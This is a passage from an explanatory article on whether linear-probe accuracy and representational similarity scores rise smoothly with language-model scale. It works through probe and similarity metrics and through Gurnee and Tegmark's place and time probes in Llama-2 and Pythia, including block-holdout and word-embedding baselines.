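# How linear-probe accuracy and representational similarity change with model scale

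## What do linear probes and similarity scores measure?

Linear probes and representational similarity scores are two ways to study the numbers a neural network computes internally, rather than its outputs. A linear probe is a simple statistical model that uses these numbers to predict some fact about an input, such as a city's latitude when the input is the city's name. A similarity score measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Researchers have reported that probe accuracy and similarity scores both rise as models grow. If the rise is regular enough, it might help to forecast what future models will be able to do. Judging whether it can requires being clear about what probes and similarity scores measure, and what it means for a model to grow.

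### Tokens, layers and activations

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly by mixing in information from the tokens before it. The network then uses a token's vector from the last layer to predict the next token.

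The vector at a given token and layer is the network's activation there, also called its representation of the input. The number of entries in the vector is the network's width. In Meta's Llama-2 family, the width ranges from 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Few of these entries have an obvious meaning on their own, so researchers need tools to interpret them.

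### How a probe works

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed fitting a separate small linear model, called a probe, to the activations of each layer. The paper compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Fitting a probe adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the network unchanged.

A study of geography shows the procedure. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected 39,585 names of places around the world with their coordinates. They ran each name through a language model and saved the activation at the name's last token, at every layer. For one layer this gives a matrix $A$ with a row for each place and a column for each number in the activation. The coordinates form a second matrix, $Y$, with two columns. They then split the places into a training set and a test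 set, and on the training set fitted a ridge regression, which finds the weights

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y .$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate could fit chance patterns in the training places. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training set, predicting each place from a fit to the others. They then applied $\hat W$ to the test places, scored the predictions, and repeated the procedure for the next layer.

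A linear probe needs to be scored on unseen examples, because a probe with more weights than training examples can usually reproduce the training labels exactly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy also depends on the layer probed. In the image classifier ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 94% of validation images after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Comparing a small model with a large one therefore also requires choosing which layers to compare.

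For continuous targets such as latitude the usual score is held-out $R^2$, the share of the variable's variance that the probe explains on test examples:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the mean. Suppose three test cities lie at latitudes 10, 40 and 70, and the probe predicts 20, 40 and 60. The squared errors add up to 200, against 1,800 for someone who guesses 40 every time, so $R^2$ is about 0.89. A probe that put the cities in reverse order, at 70, 40 and 10, would score −3. Zero is no better than guessing the mean, and there is no lower limit.

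Many targets are categories instead. A classification probe computes a weighted sum of the activation $h$ for each class and converts the sums into probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$. Fitting minimises cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the correct class a low probability. With two classes, this is logistic regression. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses logistic regression, with a penalty on the squared weights like the one above, to separate true statements from false ones. Its examples come in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" (true) and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" (false).

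The score they report derives from AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, with false statements as the positives, a probe might score three false statements at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true ones at 0.5 and 0.2. The false statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe that scored statements at random would average 0.5. Unlike plain accuracy, AUROC doesn't require a threshold above which a statement counts as false.

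Wu and Wei work with probe error,

$$E = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC},$$

the distance left to a perfect probe. The change looks cosmetic but it matters for trends. Imagine three models of increasing size with AUROCs of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The gains shrink from 0.10 to 0.05, and the curve seems to be levelling off. The error, meanwhile, halves each time, from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0.05, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A score with a ceiling at 1 has to bend as it nears the ceiling, whatever the network is doing.

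### What a good probe score establishes

A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of a layer's activations can predict a variable, a property researchers call decodability. As Alain and Bengio pointed out, this is different from how much information the layer contains. A photograph of a lion printed as raw bytes contains all the information in the picture, but a reader would struggle to recognise the lion. No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, but decodability can improve with depth even as the total information falls.

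Probe accuracy can improve across layers even when the network is untrained. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognition network before training, its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A score therefore needs a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several, including untrained networks and static word embeddings, which assign each word the same vector in every context.

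A probe's accuracy can also reflect what the probe itself learned from its training labels. To check for this, Belinkov describes the control task of Hewitt and Liang, who replaced the real labels with random ones so that only a probe that memorises could succeed. Nonlinear probes tended to do well on both tasks, while linear probes tended to do much better on the real one. This is the main argument for keeping probes linear, but linear probes can also learn some of the answer from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark note that a network might store only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn each country's latitude from the training labels, which would make it seem as if the network stored a map.

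A probe's success in decoding a variable does not show that the network uses that variable. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% for a matched network whose training sentences varied in tense. Much of the signal came from pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison, starting from random word vectors instead cut the accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

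These were small networks of an older design, and the probe had a hidden layer, so the percentages are weak evidence about current language models. The same reasoning applies to language models, with one qualification. They learn to predict text of every kind, and almost any fact helps predict some of it, so incidental storage may be a weaker explanation for them than for a network with one narrow task. A language model could still encode a variable in readable form without using it to answer a particular question. To show that the model uses the variable, an experimenter has to change the activation and check whether the output changes accordingly.

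### Comparing two networks

Similarity scores need no labels. The usual ones compare which inputs are close together and which are far apart in each network, rather than comparing individual neurons, because a neuron in one network has no set counterpart in another. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce much the same arrangement of inputs in different coordinates, and two models may have different widths.

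*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the common set-up, in which two networks process the same $n$ inputs and their activations form matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input. The inputs can also be pairs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared a vision model with a language model by giving the first an image and the second its caption. They hypothesize that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality even when their training data and objectives differ.

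Researchers must also choose which differences between representations a similarity score should ignore. Most want it to ignore rotation, which preserves the distances between points, and uniform scaling, which changes all distances by the same factor. A general invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and squash others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argued against ignoring these changes, and proved that a score that ignored them would be useless for wide networks. Once a network has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, some linear map can generally turn any arrangement of the inputs into any other, so every pair of networks gets the same score. This problem matters in practice for large models. Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 inputs, far fewer than the width of Llama-2-7B.

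The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the simplest of the three in common use. For each input $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first network, $N_X(i)$, and in the second, $N_Y(i)$. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$m_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

In a simplified example with five words and $k=2$, each network has a single neuron, so every word is a point on a line. Network 1 places the animals together, while Network 2 places the horse with the vehicles.

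| Word | Position in network 1 | Position in network 2 | Neighbours in network 1 | Neighbours in network 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 20 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | 3 | 70 | dog, cat | car, bus | 0 |
| car | 7 | 80 | bus, horse | horse, bus | 2 |
| bus | 9 | 95 | car, horse | car, horse | 2 |

The networks share 8 of a possible 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. Unrelated networks would average 0.5 because there are so few words to choose from. Rotating or scaling the positions doesn't affect the score, so it doesn't matter that the second network's positions are on a scale roughly ten times larger. Exact distances don't matter either, as long as each word keeps the same neighbours, so moving the bus from 95 to 110 would leave the score at 0.8. The score also ignores the order of the neighbours, so "bus, horse"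 and "horse, bus" count as a perfect match.

Huh and colleagues used $k=10$. They chose a nearest-neighbour score partly because their first attempt with another score, CKA, had shown only a very weak trend. They also argued that exactly how far apart two models place an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is reasonable, but the measure behind the best-known convergence result was still not the first one they tried. Klabunde and colleagues describe a version that divides by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined, instead of by $k$. Two networks that share 5 of 10 neighbours for every input score 0.50 by the formula above and 0.33 by this version.

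CKA, or centred kernel alignment, uses every pair of inputs. In its linear form it starts from the inner products between all rows of each matrix, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. An inner product is large when two activations are long and point the same way. With the centring matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which subtracts averages, the raw agreement between the two tables is

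$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

and CKA rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) note in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that the two networks must be given the same inputs but can differ in width. Rotating or uniformly scaling the activations does not change CKA. It does depend on distances, and the directions in which activations vary most dominate the result. With one neuron per network, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two lists of positions, which is 0.85 for the five words.

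RSA, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. It lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, write it as

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho_S\big(\mathrm{vec}(D_X),\,\mathrm{vec}(D_Y)\big),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the tables of pairwise distances, $\mathrm{vec}$ lists each pair once, and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks only. RSA therefore discards the sizes of the distances but keeps their order, over all pairs and not just close ones. For the five words, with plain distance along the line, it comes to 0.73. The pair of horse and car does much of the damage, being the fifth-closest of the ten pairs in network 1 and the closest in network 2.

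Whether rotating the activations changes an RSA score depends on the distance used. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distance, but it can change correlation distance, which the original version of RSA used. Correlation distance is one minus the correlation between two activations. Computing it subtracts each activation's average over neurons, and rotating the axes can change that average. An RSA result is therefore not fully defined unless the paper names the distance.

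The same two toy networks thus score 0.80, 0.85 or 0.73, depending on the similarity score used. Raw values from different scores are not comparable, and "more similar" is meaningless without specifying which differences count.

### Four meanings of "bigger" and "better"

Claims that a measure "rises with scale" conflate at least four quantities. The number of parameters, $N$, is the number of adjustable weights in the network, and the amount of training data, $D$, is measured in tokens. Together they determine the training compute, which for a transformer is $C \approx 6ND$ arithmetic operations. Language-modelling loss measures how badly the trained model predicts text, and benchmark scores measure how well it does on tests such as school mathematics problems or programming exercises.

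Loss depends on both parameters and data. A standard formula, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) give in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e,$$

where $e$ is a floor that neither more parameters nor more data can remove. Two models of one size can therefore differ a good deal. Llama-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B have almost the same number of parameters, but Llama-2 trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. When Gurnee and Tegmark found a striking gap between the two families' probe scores, they suspected the data. In the reports that follow, "model scale" means parameters unless a sentence names data or compute.

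Similarity studies often plot their results against a quantity other than model size. For their vision-language trend, Huh and colleagues ordered language models by one minus bits-per-byte, where bits-per-byte is a form of loss that allows for differences in how models divide text into tokens. For vision models, they counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model solved. Their evidence therefore concerns better models, which are often but not always bigger.

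Ruan and colleagues collected standard benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes built with the same recipe). A single weighted average of the benchmarks captured nearly 80% of the variation among models, and three weighted averages together captured about 97%. Within each family, that single average rose linearly with the logarithm of compute ($R^2$ above 0.9), but families differed in how much capability a given amount of compute produced.

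### Three tests for a capability axis

A capability axis is a measured quantity that tracks what models can do and that forecasters can extrapolate to models not yet built. The leading average of Ruan and colleagues is already one. They used benchmark averages of this kind to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, from weaker models only. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise credits their method with better predictions than formulas based on compute or parameter counts. A probe score or a similarity score has to compete with that, and three tests decide whether it can:

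1. It changes smoothly with scale.
2. It extrapolates to models that played no part in the fit.
3. It adds information beyond loss and benchmark scores.

Smoothness means that the measured values within a model family lie close to a simple curve. This standard is easy to meet because, as Ruan and colleagues remark, open model families usually come in only three to five sizes, and a curve with two adjustable constants will run close to most sets of three steadily rising points. The choice of score also matters, since the same measurements can appear to level off in AUROC but improve steadily in probe error.

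An extrapolation test is harder to pass by luck. The researcher fits the curve to a family's smaller models, predicts the value for a larger one, and then measures it. Wu and Wei did this and recorded each prediction before the measurement. The prediction error should be compared with the size of the trend, because an error of 0.02 is small for a quantity that changes by 0.30 across a family but large for one that changes by 0.03.

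A measure can meet both of these requirements and still be useless to a forecaster. If probe error were an exact function of loss, it would be as smooth and predictable as loss, but anyone who knew the loss would learn nothing by fitting a probe. To be useful, the measure has to improve predictions of some other ability beyond what the loss and benchmark scores already allow. A measure that tracks loss closely leaves little room for that improvement. Huh and colleagues found that agreement with vision models rises linearly with language-modelling performance, so their score has this problem.

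## Are place and time easier to decode from larger language models?

Within a model family, place and time are mostly easier to decode from larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark, whose geography probe was the example above, found that held-out $R^2$ rose with each increase in Llama-2's size on all six of their datasets. It rose much faster on some datasets than on others, and for places, part of the improvement disappears when the probe is tested on a region it never trained on.

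### The datasets and the scores

Three of the datasets contain places and three contain things with a date. The world set contains cities, natural features and buildings whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The US set adds counties, zip codes and colleges, and the New York set comes from a city register of places such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The time probes predict the year in which a historical figure died (between 1000 BC and AD 2000), the release date of a song, film or book since 1950, or the publication date of a *New York Times* headline from the 2010s. All works by one creator are kept on the same side of the train-test split, as are all buildings in one New York complex, to stop answers leaking from training to test. The world set overrepresents English-speaking countries. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that it has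 many more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country.

They probed every layer of the three Llama-2 models and of six Pythia models ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives held-out $R^2$ for Llama-2 at 60% of the network's depth.

| Dataset | Entries | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
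| New York places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Reading all the models at 60% depth is reasonable because $R^2$ rises smoothly through roughly the first half of the layers and then levels off. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the probes on world places and historical figures and also measured $R^2$ at the token embeddings, before any layer has mixed in context. The $R^2$ for latitude there is 0.49 in Llama-2-7B and 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B. At the best layer it is 0.88 and 0.76, so the difference between the two models arises in the layers.

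The scores depend little on whether the probe is linear. Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probe, with 256 hidden neurons, improved scores by at most 0.02 and did worse in half of the 18 comparisons. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude also made little difference. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores markedly, and probing a headline at its closing full stop instead of its last word raised them. Comparisons between model sizes therefore need identical prompts and token positions.

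Wider activations could also explain some of the larger models' advantage, since a probe with more inputs tends to score higher and the 70B model's activations are twice as wide as the 7B model's. Barenholtz compressed the activations of Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B to 300 dimensions each, and their latitude scores fell by only 0.02, to 0.86 for Llama and 0.74 for Pythia. This compares two model families rather than different sizes of Llama-2, but it suggests that extra inputs explain little of such gaps.

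### How fast does the error fall?

The share of variance that a probe leaves unexplained is $V = 1 - R^2$. Between models with $N_1$ and $N_2$ parameters, the proportional fall in $V$ per tenfold increase in parameters is

$$1 - \left(\frac{V_2}{V_1}\right)^{1/\log_{10}(N_2/N_1)} .$$

The exponent is 1 from 7B to 70B because 70 billion is ten times 7 billion. For world places, $V$ falls 25%, from 0.119 to 0.089. The last two columns below show the formula's result for each step separately.

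| Dataset | $V$ at 7B | $V$ at 70B | Fall per tenfold, 7B to 70B | Same, 7B to 13B only | Same, 13B to 70B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.119 | 0.089 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| US places | 0.201 | 0.136 | 32% | 40% | 29% |
| New York places | 0.781 | 0.641 | 18% | 8% | 21% |
| Historical figures | 0.215 | 0.165 | 23% | 29% | 21% |
| Entertainment | 0.212 | 0.115 | 46% | 28% | 51% |
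| Headlines | 0.436 | 0.254 | 42% | 53% | 37% |

The datasets improve at different rates. Entertainment improves about two and a half times as fast as New York places, and nothing about the two datasets would have let a forecaster predict this. The trends also differ in shape. If $V$ followed a power law in parameters, the last two columns would match. If it followed a power law with a floor, the rate could only slow as models grow. The rate does slow for four of the datasets, but it speeds up for New York and entertainment.

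Some of this may be noise, because the step from 7B to 13B is small and the formula magnifies slight errors in the scores. If the 13B model had scored 0.891 on world places instead of 0.896, the 39% in the table would be 28%.

Three sizes are also too few to predict precisely how well world places could be decoded from a hypothetical 700B model of the same family. A straight line through the first and last scores, with $R^2$ plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts 0.941. A power law for $V$ through the same two points predicts 0.933 and misses the 13B score by only 0.006. A power law with a floor fits all three points exactly, but it keeps $V$ above about 0.085, so it predicts 0.914. The predicted gain therefore ranges from 0.003 to 0.030, and the data are insufficient to determine which curve is right. Wu and Wei list these place and time results as a forerunner of the power laws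 they fitted to probe error.

Llama-2-70B's lead over Llama-2-7B on New York places could come from better use of clues in the names, without a map of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark took this lead as a hint that sufficiently large models could come to contain detailed maps of single cities. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well spelling alone predicts location by fitting regressions to counts of the two- to four-letter fragments in each name, with no language model. Since many New York names contain a borough or a number, spelling alone reaches an $R^2$ of 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Llama-2-7B's score of 0.22 is below that interval, and Llama-2-70B's 0.36 is inside it.

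On the other five datasets both models beat the spelling score, and the larger model beats it by more. On headlines, where spelling reaches 0.45, the 7B probe recovers 21% of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained and the 70B probe recovers 54%. This adjustment does not alter the rates in the table, because it divides every $V$ in a dataset by the same constant. It does change how impressive the starting point looks. (On world places and historical figures, fixed vectors learned for whole Wikipedia entries, not for single words, account for more of the decoding than spelling does.)

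### What the gap between Llama-2 and Pythia does to the horizontal axis

Pythia's scores also rose with model size but were lower than Llama-2's, so Gurnee and Tegmark left Pythia out of their remaining experiments. They suspected the gap came from Pythia's smaller training set (300 billion tokens, against 2 trillion for Llama-2).

The original paper shows its Pythia results only as curves, but Barenholtz's rerun gives numbers. Llama-2-7B scored 0.87 on world places and 0.78 on year of death, close to the original values, while Pythia-2.8B scored 0.74 and 0.70. The unexplained share on places is therefore 0.13 for Llama-2-7B and 0.26 for Pythia-2.8B. Llama-2-7B has 2.5 times as many parameters. Within Llama-2, a tenfold increase in parameters removes 25% of the unexplained share. At that rate, a factor of 2.5 would remove about 11%, which would lower Pythia's 0.26 to 0.23 and leave most of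 the gap. Halving the unexplained share through parameters alone would take a model roughly 240 times larger.

This calculation is rough because it applies one family's rate to another and assumes that the rate holds well outside the measured range, but the conclusion does not depend on its precision. Parameter count is a usable horizontal axis within a family of models all trained on the same amount of text, but a poor one across families.

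Training compute, which counts both parameters and data, explains more of the gap but not all of it. By the $6ND$ rule, Llama-2-7B used about 17 times the compute of Pythia-2.8B. A 25% reduction for each tenfold increase in compute would bring 0.26 down to about 0.18, still above 0.13. Extra data may help these probes more than extra parameters do, or the remaining difference may come from the choice of text, the tokenizer or the architecture. Neither study varied the data while holding the rest fixed, so Gurnee and Tegmark's explanation is plausible but untested.

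### Regions the probe has never seen

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the probe had merely learned each country's position from its training labels. They removed every place in one country from the training data, tested the probe on that country, and repeated this for each country. They did the same for each US state, New York borough, century of historical figures, decade of entertainment and year of headlines.

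This block-holdout test uses proximity error instead of $R^2$. A place's proximity error is the fraction of entities whose predicted positions are closer to the place's true position than its own predicted position is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is random. The measure penalizes a 500 km error more on the crowded US East Coast than in Siberia, because more places lie within that distance.

| Dataset | Block | Ordinary split: 7B, 13B, 70B | Block held out: 7B, 13B, 70B |
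|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071, 0.068, 0.071 | 0.170, 0.156, 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.144, 0.144, 0.121 | 0.192, 0.189, 0.188 |
| New York places | borough | 0.331, 0.319, 0.262 | 0.473, 0.470, 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.129, 0.121, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.126, 0.119 |
| Entertainment | decade | 0.147, 0.141, 0.105 | 0.158, 0.152, 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.258, 0.223, 0.182 | 0.264, 0.235, 0.200 |

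The error on unseen countries is well below random but more than twice the ordinary error, and it barely changes with model size (0.170, 0.156 and 0.164). By this measure, the 70B model is no better than the 7B model on familiar countries either, so it is unclear whether larger models get better at sorting places into known countries without having a better map. The improvement in $R^2$ from 0.881 to 0.911 does not show up in proximity error. The two scores weight mistakes differently. Large misses dominate $R^2$, while the proximity figures average over countries, so a small country counts as much as a large one. A model that sent fewer places to the wrong continent could have a higher $R^2$ and the same proximity error.

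US places are a clearer case, because the error on the ordinary split falls with model size, from 0.144 to 0.121, while the error on unseen states hardly changes (0.192 to 0.188). For time, larger models also do better on unseen years. The error on headlines from an unseen year falls from 0.264 to 0.200, nearly as much as on the ordinary split, and the error on historical figures falls by 0.014 on both tests. Holding out years is an easier test, however, because most missing years have neighbours in the training data on both sides, so the probe only needs to interpolate between them.

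When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the probe's predictions for countries it had not been trained on, it tended to put a country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features and that the probe memorises the conversion from the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They also conceded that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, such as membership of regions that cut across borders, could produce the same pattern.

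Barenholtz's results make the second possibility more plausible. With whole continents held out, every representation tested gave a negative $R^2$. A hypothetical predictor that is given each place's true country and always guesses that country's average coordinates scores 0.96, above Llama-2-70B's 0.911. Better recognition of countries alone could therefore account for the whole range of scores in the first table. Knowledge of location within countries also improves, but from a low base. Within countries, predicted and true latitude correlate at 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.35 for Llama-2-7B.

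In a related test, Gurnee and Tegmark held out kinds of things instead of regions, for example training on songs and films and testing on books. Model size helped more in this test. The error on unseen kinds of US places fell from 0.262 to 0.203 as models grew, though the error on world places barely changed (0.151 to 0.147). The probes carried over to new kinds fairly well except on entertainment, where the 70B model's error rose from 0.159 to 0.271 on unseen kinds.

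### Individual neurons

These results do not show that the models use the information the probes decode. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. They found several in the Llama-2 models that track location or date across all the kinds of entity in a dataset. These neurons developed from next-token prediction alone, so at least a crude version of the geometry comes from the model and not from the supervised probe.

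One such neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts saying that a work by a named creator "was written in 19", fixed this neuron's activation at a series of values, and recorded the model's probabilities for the next token. Changing the activation could change the predicted decade for a famous song, film and book. They also set individual neurons to zero and looked for the text where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron this was text about climate types, and for another it was phrases such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", where the next word is "Europe".

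The interventions are good evidence that Llama-2-7B uses some of this information. They have no bearing on the size trend, because all of them were done on the 7B model. It is unknown whether the 70B model relies more heavily on its more accurate representation.

### Does the trend hold in newer families?

No one appears to have published a direct replication that runs the six datasets through every size of a recent model family such as Qwen3. Garg checked a single Llama-2-7B probe, getting 0.218 on New York against the original 0.219, and took the other scores from the original paper. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses the entertainment and US data, but only to look for curved structures in Llama-2-7B's activations. The evidence on size comes from studies of related quantities.

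*Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (Abdi, Hermosillo Valadez and Yerebakan, 2024), the study closest in method, also uses Llama-2, but probes for the positions of 117 landmarks in the human body. The average error fell from 8.3 to 7.9 to 6.9 normalised units as the models grew, compared with 20.7 for a baseline that uses the position of the landmark with the most similar name. But the test set has only about 35 landmarks and individual errors vary by about 6 units, so each average is uncertain by roughly 1. The drop of 1.4 from the smallest model to the largest is therefore weak evidence that position is easier to decode from larger models.

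In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested newer models and a wider range of sizes: Qwen2.5 from 1.5B to 72B and Llama 3 from 1B to 70B. They asked each model to rate how similar pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 are. Larger models tended to treat years as closer together the further they were from about 2025. They then fitted linear probes to test which measure of distance the activations encoded. In the 1B and 3B Llama models, the probes mainly recovered the numerical distance between the years. In the 8B and 70B models, they recovered distance measured from the present nearly as well. The pattern differed in the Qwen models, where numerical distance became easier to decode in the early layers and distance from the present peaked in the later ones.

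They also selected neurons that respond more to "Year: 1874" than to "Number: 1874", and tested how well the activations follow the logarithm of a year's distance from 2025. The fit generally improved with model size, and one layer of Qwen2.5-72B reached an $R^2$ of 0.756 for past years. This supports the claim that time is easier to decode from larger models, but the trend is hard to summarize in a single curve. Model size seems to affect both which variable a model encodes and how accurately it does so, and a probe for one fixed variable would miss the change in variable.

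Tests of models' outputs, rather than their activations, show a similar mix for places. In *GPSBench* (2026), a benchmark on geographic coordinates, Qwen3-30B matched coordinates to the right country 73.2% of the time and Qwen3-235B 86.5%. They matched coordinates to the right city only 0.8% and 2.8% of the time, respectively. Scale helped most at the coarse level, where the Llama-2 probes also do best. A model's activations may still encode a location when the model fails to name the city.

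For durations, the improvement with size is uneven. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, wrote scenarios with time horizons from one day to 500 years. At each layer they trained a probe to tell short horizons from long ones, then measured how closely positions along the probe's direction follow the logarithm of the horizon. The $R^2$ of that fit, averaged over layers, was 0.923, 0.944, 0.936 and 0.954 for Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B. The largest model is best, but the 8B model is worse than the 4B, and the whole range is only 0.03. This $R^2$ describes how well a line fits ten averaged points, so it isn't comparable with the held-out scores for Llama-2. The unevenness is clearer across families, where Pythia-12B came last of the seven models at 0.905, behind Gemma2-2B, which scored 0.921 with about a sixth as many parameters.

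## How much of this decoding could word associations alone support?

Word associations alone support much of the decoding of place and time, though less than language models do. Barenholtz reran the Llama-2 and Pythia probes and also fitted the same ridge regression to static word embeddings of the same names. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. The vector for "Lake Victoria" is the average of the vectors for "lake" and "Victoria", and "Victoria" has the same vector whether it means a lake, a queen or an Australian state. Because no network processes the name in context, whatever a probe recovers from these averages is a lower limit on what associations can support.

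### Word vectors and entity vectors

Barenholtz used three public word embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, each with 300 numbers per word. Held-out $R^2$ was 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 respectively for world places, and 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. The published Llama-2 scores are higher, at 0.88 to 0.91 for world places and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death.

An earlier study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), had found no such gap. It probed 3,527 cities and measured the reduction in error, in kilometres, relative to a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With linear probes, the reduction was 50% for Word2Vec's static vectors, 45% for the language model BERT, 56% for its larger version and 36% for GPT-2. Larger versions did better than smaller ones, but only the large BERT beat the static vectors. Llama-2-7B, which is about 20 times the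 size of the large BERT, beats static vectors easily.

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, trained on the links around that article and the words near those links. These vectors are also static. They exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, and the table below compares all representations on those entries only, which are easier than the rest.

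| Representation | Places: $R^2$ (latitude, longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: $R^2$ | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
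| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors have about the same $R^2$ as Pythia-2.8B on places and as Llama-2-7B on year of death. But their median error on places is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama's. Large errors dominate $R^2$, so Pythia must place most names fairly well and a minority very badly.

The comparison also favours the entity vectors in two ways, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each name is already matched to the right entity, whereas a language model has to infer the match from text. The vectors are also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the place names. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof rather than a fair competitor.

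The second and third rows of the table come from the same embedding and corpus, and knowing which place is meant raises $R^2$ by 0.13 to 0.18. A larger language model could therefore gain much of its advantage over a smaller one just by getting better at recognising entities from their names, without changing how it arranges them in space.

### Why word counts contain coordinates

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such a simple method works at all. Word embeddings approximately encode, for each pair of words $i$ and $j$,

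$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

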